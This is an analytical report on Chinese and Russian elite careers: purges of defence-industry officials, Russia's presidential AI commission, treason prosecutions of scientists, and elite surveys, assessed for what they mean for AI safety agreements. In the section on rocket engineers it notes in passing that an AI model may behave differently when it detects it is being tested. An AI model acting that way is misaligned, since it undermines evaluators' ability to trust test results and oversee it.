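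Few of the Chinese leaders with defence-industry careers would normally attend AI talks, because more of them run provinces than ministries. Ding and Tang list 15 such leaders among the full members of the 2022 Central Committee. By 2024, six of the 15 were party secretaries or governors, and only two headed ministries (the Ministry of Education and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology). A provincial leader can help or obstruct inspectors who want to visit a local data centre, but would not normally negotiate the inspection agreement.

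### From spacecraft to Xinjiang

Ma Xingrui's career shows how an engineer can reach the Politburo. He was born in 1959 in China's far north-east and earned a doctorate in mechanics at the Harbin Institute of Technology. By the mid-1990s he was a professor and a vice-president there. In 1996 he moved to the Chinese Academy of Space Technology, which builds spacecraft, and became chief engineer of the Shijian-5 satellite programme.

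Ma then rose through management. In 2007 he took charge of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state company that makes launch vehicles, satellites and strategic missiles and had 174,000 employees by 2022. By 2013 he was head of the national space agency and chief commander of the Chang'e 3 mission, which put a lander on the Moon. *The Careers of China's Rocket Scientists in the Party Leadership* (Cheng Li, 2022) notes that the heads of the most important state companies already have the rank of vice-minister. Someone like Ma can therefore enter politics near the top.

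In 2015 Ma became party secretary of Shenzhen, home to much of China's electronics industry. He then became governor of Guangdong, the surrounding province, and in 2021 party secretary of Xinjiang, where the state has carried out mass repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims. He joined the Politburo in 2022. His last job was deputy head of a party group on rural affairs, according to Reuters' *China purges third Politburo member in deepening anti-graft drive* (2026).

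The party began investigating Ma in April 2026 and expelled him in July. Prosecutors now have the case. Xinhua's *Ma Xingrui expelled from CPC, public office* (2026) lists the official charges, which include taking bribes, trading power and money for sex, and letting relatives profit from his position.

For five years at CASC, Ma's deputy was Yuan Jiajun, another spacecraft engineer, who had been deputy commander of China's first Shenzhou spacecraft system at 33. Yuan also moved into provincial government and joined the Politburo in 2022, as party secretary of Chongqing. The party has announced no case against him. Four years ago, a forecaster using biographical data would have given the two men much the same prospects.

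### Are defence managers a different kind of official?

Writers on Chinese politics often distinguish military-industrial officials from other technocrats. These officials rose as managers in state defence, aerospace, nuclear or shipbuilding firms. If the distinction is right, it would matter for an AI agreement, because they might be unusually secretive, good at running large projects, and wary of the United States.

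Work in China's defence industry is secretive, which makes it a clear example of a securitised career path, even though few of the people on it ever wore a uniform. According to Asia Society, the authorities check applicants' political backgrounds before admitting them to military engineering schools, and investigate them more thoroughly if they go on to work in the industry. In Mao's time, its factories had code numbers instead of names, and many were in remote mountains. Ding and Tang add that research still stays largely within particular companies and institutes. They quote a Chinese centre that promotes cooperation between military and civilian industry, which complained in 2017 about "the siloing of information channels".

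All this describes where these officials worked, and nobody has compared how much information they share in office with how much other politicians share. Some evidence goes against the stereotype. Yuan spent about 18 months as a research fellow in Germany, and he and Ma both belonged to the International Academy of Astronautics, which is based in Paris. The space programme can also be very public when the news is good. The launch of China's space station drew 310 million live views on Weibo, a social media site, according to China-US Focus. An incident notification channel would depend on how such officials handle bad news, which is harder to find out.

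The evidence on project management is better, because it is easy to tell whether a spacecraft worked. Under Yuan, China launched Shenzhou 2 to Shenzhou 5, the last of which carried its first astronaut. A researcher in Hong Kong told the South China Morning Post that Ma and Yuan had promised a series of goals for the space programme and "delivered 100 per cent". But engineers whose rockets failed presumably did not become party secretaries, so the successes of those who did cannot show that the industry produces better managers in general. These managers also had generous funding and a clear goal. An official enforcing an AI agreement across rival ministries, private companies and the army may have neither.

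The claim about the United States rests mostly on anecdotes. Zhang Guoqing lived in Tehran from 1989 to 1993, when China was under Western sanctions and his company was selling arms to Iran. Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who led China's missile programme after the United States deported him in 1955, helped train both Ma and Yuan. Such men might naturally see the United States as an adversary that withholds technology, but Zhang also attended an executive programme at Harvard. Yu warns against inferring officials' political beliefs from their time abroad or their command of languages, and we should be just as cautious about inferring them from time in an arms company. None of these sources includes a survey of the officials' opinions, and honest answers would be hard to get.

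Writers also disagree about whether such careers make officials safer for Xi. China-US Focus argues that they do, because aerospace managers spend most of their lives in technical work and only a short time in any province, so they have little local support and depend on the top leader. They resemble the "weak experts" whom Liu thinks Xi prefers. Ding and Tang emphasise how well the managers know one another. Yuan, Ma and two others in senior posts had each served as a deputy to Zhang Qingwei. Ding and Tang do not consider the group a faction yet, because none of its members has reached the Politburo Standing Committee, but they think it could become one. If they are right, Xi's promotions may have given these officials a power base they previously lacked.

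The group is also smaller than the attention it gets would suggest. Ding and Tang count 17 members in the 2017 Central Committee and 15 in the 2022 one. The group went from no Politburo seats to four, but its members held leading provincial posts in only six places during the later term, down from 13 in the earlier one. Much larger estimates use broader definitions. China-US Focus found 46 people with aerospace backgrounds in the 2017 committee, but this includes serving soldiers and alternate members, and only 12 of the 46 were civilians with full membership.

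### What a rocket engineer would know about AI

Nobody appears to have tested whether training in rocketry or nuclear engineering helps a politician judge the risks of AI, so one can only compare the work done in those fields with the work of judging AI risks.

Rocket engineers know that a small fault can destroy a mission. They learn to investigate minor anomalies, to ask what a test failed to cover, and to delay a launch that many people want. These habits would be useful to someone supervising a company that trains frontier models. But rocket engineers build to a specification and can calculate roughly what loads a rocket must bear, while AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. An engineer who assumes that a system is safe once it has passed its tests could therefore be too confident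 about AI, and might be harder to correct than a lawyer who knows he needs advice.

Nuclear safety is probably better preparation. Li Ganjie studied it in France and became director of China's National Nuclear Safety Administration in 2006. A nuclear regulator has to think about accidents that are very unlikely but very damaging, and cannot simply take the word of the people who run the plant. Anyone verifying an AI agreement would face the same problem. But when Yu described Li's career in 2023, Li was head of the Central Organisation Department, choosing officials, and had no part in regulating technology.

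These leaders' technical knowledge is also old. Cheng Li lists AI among the fields in which the new technocrats often have expertise, but the people he describes in detail trained in aeronautics, nuclear engineering, environmental engineering and weapons. According to Ding and Tang, Yuan and Ma left the aerospace sector in 2012, Zhang left the arms industry in 2013, and Liu Guozhong left it in 1985. All four moved into politics before large language models existed. Huai Jinpeng, the education minister, comes closest to being an exception in Ding and Tang's list. He is a computer scientist who taught at a Beijing university until 2015.

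Asia Society makes a similar criticism of the engineers who led China in the 1990s and 2000s, saying that their technical knowledge was out of date by the time they took office. It regards today's leaders as far better engineers. That is probably right, but they would still need advisers on AI, as most elected politicians would. Their training may help them choose good advisers and follow arguments about probabilities, which could matter more for an AI agreement than being able to read code.

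### Purges from 2023 to 2026

The purges began to reach technical posts in 2023. That October, China dismissed its defence minister, Li Shangfu, an engineer who had run a satellite launch centre. In December, China's main political advisory body removed three defence-industry executives: the chairman of CASC, the chairman of the arms maker Norinco, and a deputy general manager of another missile company. The Norinco chairman, Liu Shiquan, was among the 20 rising aerospace leaders whose careers Cheng Li had examined in 2022.

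By November 2026 the Central Committee total had reached 37 full members and 15 alternates, according to IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), which summarises an analysis in The Diplomat. Nearly 20 other full members missed the October meeting, though only three of them were formally under investigation.

The purges have hit the armed forces hardest. The party's Central Military Commission, which commands them, began the term with seven members and now has two, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who used to run discipline inspection in the military. Of the 33 people whose expulsion the party confirmed in October, 16 were military figures. The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the party, identified another seven as senior officials or executives in the defence industry (黃, 2026, *中共五中全會爆9大異常！33高官遭除黨籍創新高 軍委人事、習接班問題引關注*). That figure needs confirmation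 from a less partisan source. If it is right, about 70% of those expelled came from the armed forces or the defence industry.

The purges also reached civilian technocrats. *中共五中全會出席率創歷史最低* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, lists the former industry minister Jin Zhuanglong, an aerospace engineer, among those expelled. In November the party announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the environmental engineer who was party secretary of Shanghai. Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026) mentions only suspected severe violations of discipline and laws, which The Straits Times' *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, state media reports* (2026) describes as a common euphemism for corruption. Chen had spent ten years in Britain, earned a doctorate at Imperial College London and been president of Tsinghua University, so few people in the Politburo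 would have found it easier to talk to foreign scientists.

Chen was the fourth member of this Politburo to fall, after Ma and its only two generals, He Weidong and Zhang Youxia. Two of Yu's five scientists, Chen and Ma, are therefore in trouble, while none of the other 17 civilian members is.

The numbers are too small to show that this is a campaign against scientists, though it looks like one. If the party had picked two of the 22 civilians at random, both would have been among Yu's five about 4% of the time. With the longer list of eight technocrats, the figure rises to 12%. Choosing the definition of a technocrat after seeing who fell can therefore make the pattern look stronger or weaker.

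The reasons for the purges are also uncertain. An opinion article in The Week, *The purge of Ma Xingrui and its political implications* (2026), connects Ma's fall with the purge of the Rocket Force, the military branch that operates China's missiles. The connection is plausible, since Ma's old company makes strategic missiles, but the official charges against him do not mention it. Corruption alone may explain the purges. Defence companies spend enormous sums in secret, so their managers have unusual opportunities to steal, and a leader can easily make a case against any of them. Bishop wrote of Chen in *Another Politburo member goes down* (2026), "We have no idea what got him in trouble." The rumours in the preceding weeks had been about Yuan Jiajun.

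The rate of removal is not especially high. Losing 37 of 205 full members in four years is roughly 5% a year, whereas the median autocrat in Baturo and Olar's study dismissed about one in seven of his top officials annually. The comparison is rough, because their figure covers a smaller circle of people, and many Chinese officials lose their seats at the regular congresses. In China, though, a purge can end in prison and often comes without warning, so it is much harder for a foreign government to plan for than a counterpart's retirement.

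Career records cannot yet show whether the purges have put less competent people in technical posts. They show who left, but nobody has systematically compared the replacements' qualifications with their predecessors'. At the October meeting, only ten alternates moved up to fill the seats of 24 expelled full members, and the party named no new members of the military commission. In the short run, vacancies may do more harm than poor appointments, because a ministry or command without a settled leader is unlikely to take on new commitments about AI, however capable its engineers are.

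### Choices for 2027

The next party congress is due in the second half of 2027. Experts widely expect Xi to keep the top post for a fourth term, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher discipline, and Xi's authority, key at China's Communist Party's fifth plenum* (2026). The October meeting gave no sign of a successor. The party has already begun to reshuffle officials at the level below him. Two days before the meeting, it announced changes in six provinces, including two new party secretaries and six officials in line to become governors, according to AsiaOne's *China's Communist Party names new provincial chiefs ahead of fifth plenum* (2026).

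In 2024 Ding and Tang worked out who could rise to the Standing Committee if the party kept to its customary age limit. Ten Politburo members would be young enough to compete for the six seats besides Xi's, and three of them, Yuan Jiajun, Zhang Guoqing and Liu Guozhong, came from military industry. Ma would have been too old anyway, but Chen was young enough, so his fall probably leaves nine candidates.

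Zhang's prospects seem to have improved. In December 2026 he took over Chen's post in Shanghai while remaining a vice-premier, according to CNA's *China's Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing will serve as Shanghai party chief* (2026). Xi held the same post in 2007. The appointment suggests that Xi has not given up on defence managers as a group, even if he has lost confidence in some of them. Zhang now has two demanding jobs, perhaps because the purges have left fewer people whom Xi trusts to do either.

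## Career records of Russia's elite and the officials who handle AI

Researchers often study how many of China's leaders are engineers, but for Russia they more often study how many leaders came from the armed forces and the security services. Putin was a KGB officer and gave high posts to former colleagues, so many observers concluded that people like him had taken over the state. If they are right, people trained to guard secrets would decide how much Russia reveals about its AI. But published estimates of how many leaders have this background can differ by a factor of two for the same year.

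### How many siloviki?

The best-known estimate of the share of military and security people in the Russian elite comes from the sociologist Olga Kryshtanovskaya and the political scientist Stephen White. In *Putin's Militocracy* (2003), they reported that it had risen from 3.7% in 1988 to 25.1% in 2002. They later put it at 42% for February 2008.

Rivera and Rivera (2018), in *The Militarization of the Russian Elite under Putin*, object to the arithmetic. Kryshtanovskaya and White had taken five groups of officials, worked out the percentage of siloviki in each, and averaged the five percentages. For 2002 the calculation looks like this:

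| Group | Members | Military or security background | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 24 | 14 | 58.3% |
| Government | 58 | 19 | 32.8% |
| Regional heads | 88 | 9 | 10.2% |
| Federation Council (upper house) | 168 | 25 | 14.9% |
| State Duma (lower house) | 448 | 42 | 9.4% |
| Average of the five shares | | | 25.1% |
| Everyone counted once | 786 | 109 | 13.9% |

Averaging the shares gives one member of the Security Council as much weight as about 19 Duma deputies. If everyone counts equally, the 2002 figure falls to 13.9%, and the 2008 figure falls from 42% to 20.5%.

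Rivera and Rivera also collected 2,539 biographies from four editions of a Moscow directory of the elite, from 2001 to 2006. In each edition, between 12% and 14% of the people had worked in the armed forces, police or security services. The sample includes journalists and cultural figures, who lower the share, and serving commanders, who raise it.

Kryshtanovskaya and White can fairly be criticized for giving no reason for averaging the groups. But counting individuals also has a drawback, because it gives a backbench deputy the same weight as someone who advises Putin on war. The first two rows of the table matter most for an AI agreement, and siloviki held between a third and three-fifths of the places in those rows. Rivera and Rivera accept that siloviki may have come to dominate the top leadership, though not the elite as a whole. Civilians are clearly the majority at lower levels, as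 they were among the deputy ministers who served between 2018 and 2024.

Individual officials can also be hard to classify. Riddle's *Is Russia a Militocracy* cites Yevgeny Zinichev, a former emergencies minister who had served in the KGB, guarded Putin and held a post in the FSB's anti-terrorism unit. A career soldier would be in the same category despite having quite different experience. The article therefore favours looking at officials' social ties.

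The siloviki also don't all want the same things. Rivera and Rivera cite research on the old rivalry between the army and the intelligence services, whose job includes watching the army. They also cite a 2008 survey in which army officers judged Putin's record far more harshly than security officers did. Stanovaya, an analyst of Russian politics, adds that the FSB is divided and that some senior security officials have been prosecuted. A promise from the head of one service would therefore not bind the others.

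### Soviet families

In *Long Soviet shadows*, Snegovaya and Petrov (2022) traced the careers and families of Putin's elite and found that about 60% had ties to the Soviet nomenklatura, which had made up only 1–3% of the population. They thought that interest in siloviki had drawn attention away from this older pattern.

According to The Insider, the sample was the top 100 people in the elite, some of whom qualified by their official post and others by their standing among experts. People counted as having ties to the nomenklatura if they were climbing its career ladder when the Soviet Union collapsed, or if their parents had belonged to it.

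This definition is broad, and most of the ties were to the middle and lower ranks. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2025) disputes the idea of a hereditary aristocracy because the ancestors were usually minor officials such as factory directors. The comparison with 1–3% of the population probably also exaggerates the advantage. Elites in most countries come disproportionately from educated families in big cities, so it would be fairer to compare the children of Soviet officials with those of Soviet doctors and engineers.

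The two lines of research are compatible, because a KGB officer could also be a factory director's son. Neither provides much evidence about officials' technical knowledge.

### The civilian technocrats

Civilians run most of the ministries that deal with Russia's economy and digital services. Writers on Russia usually call them technocrats, but few would meet Cheng Li's definition, because the leading examples are economists, lawyers and tax officials, not engineers or scientists.

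Many of Russia's senior officials rose through one ministry or state company and then followed a patron into higher posts. Dmitry Grigorenko, now the deputy prime minister responsible for AI, spent years in the Federal Tax Service under Mikhail Mishustin and moved to the cabinet with him when Mishustin became prime minister in January 2020. Since 2017 the Presidential Administration has also run a national contest for managers called Leaders of Russia, as well as courses for future governors. These routes favour people who can run a large organisation and meet targets. They probably produce better administrators than a system based only on friendship would, but they don't test knowledge of AI.

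Technocrats have much less influence over security. According to the Financial Times, German Gref, head of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and Elvira Nabiullina, governor of the central bank, warned Putin about the economic damage an invasion would cause a month before he invaded Ukraine in 2022. He invaded anyway, and both stayed in their jobs and helped limit the damage. An official like Gref might give Putin an accurate warning about a dangerous AI system but could not count on changing his mind.

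### The commission on AI

Russia has recently built a hierarchy of bodies to manage AI. In June 2025 the government decided to set up an AI Development Centre to find successful uses of AI and spread them through the economy and public services, according to www1.ru's *Artificial Intelligence Development Center to be Established under the Government* (2025). Putin created a presidential commission on AI on 26 February 2026, and the government set up a subcommittee in March. KKMP's *The Russian government has established a subcommittee* describes the result as a three-tier system covering the federal government, the regions and law enforcement, with the presidential commission as its "unified headquarters".

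Grigorenko coordinates the centre, heads the subcommittee, and co-chairs the commission with Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the Presidential Administration. The commission's mandate includes analysing "key risks and threats" from AI and coordinating measures to "neutralize" them, according to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026). The commission is therefore the most obvious counterpart for a foreign government that wants to discuss AI safety with Russia.

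Meduza's headline mentions three of the ten members named in the article. The other seven are the two chairmen, three civilian ministers, Gref, and Tigran Khudaverdyan, a former executive of the technology company Yandex. Which of the ten count as siloviki depends on the definition, which has long been disputed. If the term covers only people who made their careers in the services, two qualify, Alexander Bortnikov of the FSB and the former bodyguard Alexei Dyumin. If it covers anyone who now runs an armed or security agency, the two are Bortnikov and the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, an economist.

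| Official | Career | Authority over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maxim Oreshkin, Presidential Administration | Bank economist, then economy minister | Co-chairs the commission and has access to Putin |
| Dmitry Grigorenko, deputy prime minister | Tax official | Co-chairs the commission and sets targets for ministries |
| Maksut Shadayev, digital minister | Civil servant and manager at a state telecoms company | Runs digital policy |
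| German Gref, Sberbank | Lawyer, then economy minister | Controls one of Russia's main AI developers |
| Andrei Belousov, defence minister | Academic economist, then first deputy prime minister | Oversees military AI |
| Alexander Bortnikov, FSB director | KGB officer from 1975 | Guards secrets and investigates treason |
| Alexei Dyumin, presidential aide | Putin's bodyguard, then deputy defence minister and a governor | Sits on the commission, with long-standing personal ties to Putin |
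| Sergei Ryabkov, deputy foreign minister | Career diplomat | Handles arms control and relations with Washington |

None of the commission members Meduza names made a career in AI research. Gref and Khudaverdyan come closest, since both have run companies that build AI and can call on their engineers. Meduza's list, which is incomplete, does not include the foreign ministry. If diplomats have no seat on the commission, they would have to negotiate about AI on instructions from a body they do not belong to.

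So far the commission and its chairmen seem to have worked mostly on getting people to use AI. Grigorenko announced in June 2026 that the government had set nearly 200 targets for introducing AI in 13 sectors of the economy, according to the Institute of the Information Society (2026). Twenty federal bodies must meet these targets, and a government information system tracks their progress in real time. An official who has to meet a target for adopting AI has a reason to keep quiet when the AI fails. Other governments also set such targets, but a Russian official who misses one may have more to lose.

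The commission's second meeting, in July, also dealt with proposals for introducing AI. The photo captions on the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) page name the ministers of finance, industry and digital development, a regional governor and people from Sberbank, Yandex and the online retailer Wildberries, but not Bortnikov or Belousov. Photographs are a poor record of attendance, but these fit the impression that the commission is mainly concerned with the economy. The security agencies may well settle their own AI policy elsewhere.

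Sberbank has a conflict of interest over AI safety agreements. It trains the GigaChat family of models and hosts AI Journey, the annual conference at which Putin speaks about AI. An agreement that covered Russian developers would have to include checks on Sberbank's models, and Herman Gref, Sberbank's chief executive, would help decide how Russia responded. American companies also try to influence the rules they will have to follow, but the Russian state controls Sberbank, and Gref has known Putin since they worked in the St Petersburg city government in the 1990s.

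### What Russian officials mean by AI risk

When Russian leaders talk about the dangers of AI, they mostly mean dangers from abroad. When Dyumin announced the commission in February 2026, he called AI a matter of "state, technological, and, in general, value sovereignty", according to the Institute of the Information Society. At a Kremlin meeting in April, Putin asked for Russian models that developers could build and train without foreign software libraries. www1.ru (2026) reported that in the defence sector, dependence on foreign models counts as a "digital time bomb".

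Putin returned to the subject at AI Journey on 26 November. According to Kommersant's *Путин* (2026), he warned that foreigners could shut everything down at the press of a button, or secretly use a program for their own ends. He also said that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests those values to millions of people.

Some of the speech was closer to Western researchers' concerns. Rutkovskaya's *Путин* (2026) reports that Putin said AI can amplify people's mistakes as well as their malice, that AI incidents had multiplied around the world, and that specialists were calling the recent wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks "black October". RBC's *Путин напомнил о «черном октябре», говоря о регулировании ИИ* (2026) adds that he wanted humans to keep control over what AI agents do, though without excessive bans.

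Cyberattacks and runaway AI agents therefore seem like possible subjects for talks. But officials who see AI incidents mainly as foreign aggression would tend to refer them to the security services. At a meeting on cybersecurity in October, Putin asked those services to coordinate more closely with business, according to CNews' *Путин призвал повысить координацию спецслужб с бизнесом на фоне гибридной агрессии* (2026). A Russian company might promptly report an incident involving its model to the FSB, which might not share the report with anyone else.

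### Treason cases against scientists

Russian scientists who deal with foreigners take a serious personal risk. The clearest cases come from research on hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound), which Putin has promoted as a Russian military strength. Between June 2022 and April 2023, the authorities arrested three leading researchers from the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk. In 2024 courts sentenced one of them, Anatoly Maslov, to 14 years in prison and another, the institute's director Alexander Shiplyuk, to 15.

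Their colleagues protested in an open letter in May 2023, writing that the institute had repeatedly checked the men's papers and talks for restricted information and found none. They asked how they could go on working when any article or conference paper might lead to a treason charge. The trials were closed, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence, and some of the accused may have given away real secrets. Even if they did, the cases still affect other scientists, who cannot tell what they can safely share.

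Contact with a friendly country such as China is no safer. Reuters reported in 2023 that investigators suspected Shiplyuk of handing over secrets at a conference there, and that he said the material was freely available online. Dmitry Kolker, a laser physicist, had also lectured in China. His family said the FSB had approved the lectures and sent an officer along. In 2022 the FSB took him from a hospital where he was being treated for advanced cancer, and he died within days.

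Russian law gives prosecutors wide discretion. In 2022 Russia made it a crime to cooperate confidentially with a foreign state or organisation in order to help it act against Russia's security, and in 2023 it raised the maximum penalty for treason from 20 years to life. A suspicious investigator could describe an unofficial conversation about a flaw in a Russian AI model in these terms.

AI researchers may be in less danger than hypersonics specialists, because much of their work is commercial and many publish openly. The risk would grow if they talked about military systems or weaknesses in models the state uses, which are also the subjects foreign governments would most like to hear about from them.

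Democracies have frightened scientists too. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department prosecuted several academics over their links with China. A judge acquitted one, Anming Hu, and prosecutors dropped the case against another, Gang Chen. A Russian scientist charged with treason could not expect either outcome, because acquittals in such cases are almost unknown.

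Written permission would protect a Russian expert only if the service that might later prosecute him had to honour it, and Kolker's case suggests that it may not have to. Foreign governments would reduce the risk by inviting several Russians together, publishing the agenda, and not asking anyone for unpublished results.

### Russia's AI diplomacy

Russia has been most consistent on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Its diplomats oppose a new treaty and argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. They also want to keep the subject in a Geneva forum that works by consensus, so Russia can block any text.

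In December 2023 the UN General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution raising concerns about these weapons. Russia, Belarus, Mali and India voted against it. A year later, only Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in opposing a similar resolution. India's vote shows that a democracy can take the same position as Russia, so authoritarian selection is not needed to explain it. Refusing a treaty is also easy for a foreign ministry, because it requires nothing from the army or the FSB.

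Russia missed the early summits on AI safety. Britain invited China but not Russia to the first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. As a result, Russian officials had fewer chances to meet the people who run AI policy and safety institutes in other countries.

Relations with Beijing are closer. In May 2024 Putin and Xi agreed to hold regular consultations on AI and to coordinate their positions on its regulation in international bodies. Putin later told the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI. These ties give Russian officials contact with better-informed Chinese colleagues, but they could use it to agree on resisting inspections as easily as to make AI safer. Moscow also offers its AI technology to other countries "without political conditions", as a foreign ministry official put it in RIA Novosti's *МИД* (2026).

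Reports about Russia's talks with Washington conflict. Ryabkov told reporters on 20 October 2026 that there was no bilateral dialogue on arms control, only occasional meetings on the sidelines of international events, according to Govorit Moskva's *Рябков указал на отсутствие диалога России и США* (2026). He thought France's turn as coordinator of the five recognised nuclear powers might lead to more such contacts. Three weeks later, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that Russia, China and the United States were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals, ahead of a planned three-way summit in Shenzhen.

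Both reports could be true, since Ryabkov was talking about bilateral arms control. Or the presidents' offices may have been handling the subject without the foreign ministry. Putin already has an envoy to Washington from outside the ministry, Kirill Dmitriev, who runs Russia's sovereign wealth fund, studied at Stanford and Harvard, and worked for Goldman Sachs. In June he predicted that cooperation with the United States on AI could begin within a year, according to Interfax's *Сотрудничество РФ и США в сфере ИИ может начаться через год* (2026). Dmitriev's job is to attract investment, so he is more likely to bring back a deal on data centres than one on safety testing.

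### Who could commit Russia?

Only Putin could commit Russia to anything that cuts across these agencies. In a 2016 survey of the Russian elite cited by Rivera and Rivera, 95% of respondents thought the president had the greatest possible influence on foreign policy, and 40% thought the same of the foreign ministry. OSW's *The Kremlin's Loyal Praetorians* (2026) describes Putin's personnel policy as conservative, with few reshuffles at the federal level. A foreign government is therefore less likely to lose its Russian counterpart to a purge than its Chinese one, although the criminal cases against deputy ministers show that the danger exists.

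The value of a promise from Putin would depend on who had to keep it. A declaration that humans will control nuclear launches needs only him and the military command, so he could make it quickly, but foreigners would find it very hard to check whether Russia kept it.

Oreshkin and Grigorenko could probably deliver more on civilian AI than their modest reputations abroad suggest. They could require companies to test their models, or add safety to the targets they already monitor. They could offer much less on military and cyber uses, where they have the least authority. Restraint in those uses may be what other countries most want from Russia, because no Russian company is among the leading developers of frontier models.

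An incident notification channel would almost certainly involve the FSB, which already runs Russia's national centre for computer incidents. In 2013 Russia and the United States set a precedent for such a channel when they agreed to exchange warnings about cyber incidents through the centres they had set up to prevent nuclear war. This arrangement gives the duty officer a legal reason to talk to Americans, which a scientist in Novosibirsk does not have. But the officer can pass on only what the FSB or the army has told him.

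Inspections would be harder still, because Bortnikov and Belousov could each object on grounds of secrecy and no civilian on the commission could overrule them. A foreign government could start by asking the commission for something smaller, such as letting Sberbank exchange safety test results with a foreign institute. If Oreshkin and Grigorenko could not get the FSB's consent for that, they would be unlikely to get it for anything more intrusive.

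## Surveys and experiments on officials' beliefs and willingness to take risks

Career records show where officials have worked, but not what they believe or how much risk they would accept. Researchers have tried to learn this by interviewing officials, giving them hypothetical choices, and watching what they do when inspectors arrive. The results are easier to understand if we separate career risk from strategic risk, because an official can be too frightened to sign a routine form and still go along with a war.

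### A hiring experiment with Chinese officials

A Chinese official asked outright whether he would hire a colleague's son over a better candidate will probably say no. A conjoint experiment is a less direct way of asking. Respondents choose between two invented candidates, each with several traits that the researcher assigns at random. One choice reveals little because the candidates differ in many ways, but over thousands of candidates the other differences balance out, and the researcher can estimate how much each trait improves a candidate's chances.

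Hanzhang Liu (2018), in *The Logic of Authoritarian Political Selection*, ran an experiment of this kind with 332 officials in 2015. (This is not the Liu who wrote about "weak experts".) Respondents had to imagine that their office was hiring one new civil servant and that two candidates had done equally well at interview. They read seven facts about each candidate, picked one, and repeated the exercise with four more pairs. These were the main results:

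| Trait | Compared with | What Liu takes it to signal | Change in chance of selection (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award for student leadership | No award | Loyalty and competence | +23 |
| Father is a government official | Father works in the private sector | Connections | +22 |
| Award for community work | No award | Loyalty and competence | +20 |
| Previous government job | No work experience | Competence | +16 |
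| Elite university | Ordinary college | Competence | +12 |
| Academic award | No award | Competence | +9 |
| Party member | Not a member | Loyalty | +8 |
| Master's degree | Bachelor's degree | Competence | +5 |

Party membership, the only trait that signals loyalty alone, helped a candidate slightly less than attending an elite university did, though the difference could be due to chance. Evidently, these officials wanted both qualities and did not have to choose between them.

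Respondents chose candidates whose fathers were officials about 66% of the time and everyone else about 45%. Candidates whose fathers were party members working in a state-owned company had no advantage, so a family's loyalty to the party does not explain the preference. Liu concludes that respondents were following their own interests at the regime's expense, because they did not consider officials' children more competent or loyal. Liu's appendix complicates this a little. Respondents did not expect officials' children to be better at carrying out tasks, but they rated them more suitable for the job, and this advantage was about as large as the one for graduates of elite universities.

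Senior and junior respondents had much the same preferences. But the invented job was always at entry level, so the experiment cannot show how officials would weigh loyalty when filling a high post. Wang, Yao and Zhang (2022), in *The competence-loyalty tradeoff in China's political selection*, argue on theoretical grounds that the central leadership should choose a mix of competent and loyal people for lower posts, then promote the more loyal among them. If the leadership does this, able recruits like those in Liu's experiment would become rarer towards the top.

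An account from Berlin's Hertie School describes how Argentina's last dictatorship gave the most desirable army commands, those near an officer's home region, to highly skilled officers who had waited a long time for one. These officers were the most likely to be resentful, and a good posting gave them a reason to stay loyal.

Liu had difficulty getting access to officials, which shaped the sample. Of the respondents, 219 filled in paper forms during training courses and degree classes in five cities, and 113 answered on their phones after Liu's contacts passed on a link. The classroom group had an average age of 33, so few of its members were close to taking part in national negotiations. The survey carried the name of a Peking University research centre, which may have reassured respondents. Candour seems to have been less of a problem than access, since officials surrounded by classmates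 favoured well-connected candidates as much as those answering privately did. This suggests that they were not hiding the preference, or perhaps that they saw no need to hide it.

The experiment shows that Chinese officials value general ability. But because the seven traits did not include the candidates' field of study, we cannot tell whether officials would choose someone who understands AI over a good administrator who does not.

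### What powerful Russians told interviewers

The Survey of Russian Elites covers people in more senior positions and a much longer period. Between 1993 and 2020, researchers carried out 1,909 interviews in eight waves. *Survey of Russian Elites 2020* (Rivera, Bray and colleagues, 2020) describes the eighth wave, in which a Moscow firm interviewed 245 people in February and March 2020, 35 from each of seven groups: the executive, parliament, the armed forces and security services, state-owned companies, private business, the media, and universities and research institutes. The executive group consisted of ministers, deputy ministers, heads of agencies and departments, and presidential advisers, some of whom probably held the kind of post that would handle an AI agreement.

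Their opinions had changed a good deal since the previous wave.

| View | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The United States threatens Russia's security | 80% | 57% |
| The United States is hostile to Russia | 88% | 69% |
| The growth of US military power is a serious danger | 42% | 62% |
| A Western information war is a serious danger | 19% | 44% |
| Russia's failure to solve its internal problems is a serious danger | 54% | 70% |
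| Russia may use its armed forces to protect friendly countries | 29% | 42% |

(A serious danger here means a score of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.)

*Russian elites are more militaristic, expansionist and anti-American* (The Monkey Cage, 2016) reported that all three attitudes had reached their highest level since 1993 in the 2016 survey wave. Within four years, the share of elites who saw the United States as a threat fell by 23 points. Russia did not replace its elite in that time, so the way it selects officials cannot explain the change. Relations between the two governments, or signals from the Kremlin, must have mattered more.

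Career background does matter for some questions. Interviewers asked whether people would prefer China, the European Union or the United States as a partner for Russia. The published percentages imply that about three of the 35 military and security officers chose the European Union, compared with roughly a third of everyone else. About 16 officers chose China, compared with a quarter of everyone else, and none chose the United States. Each officer shifts the group's result by almost three percentage points, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Western governments would probably find a delegation from the security services harder to deal with than one from a civilian ministry.

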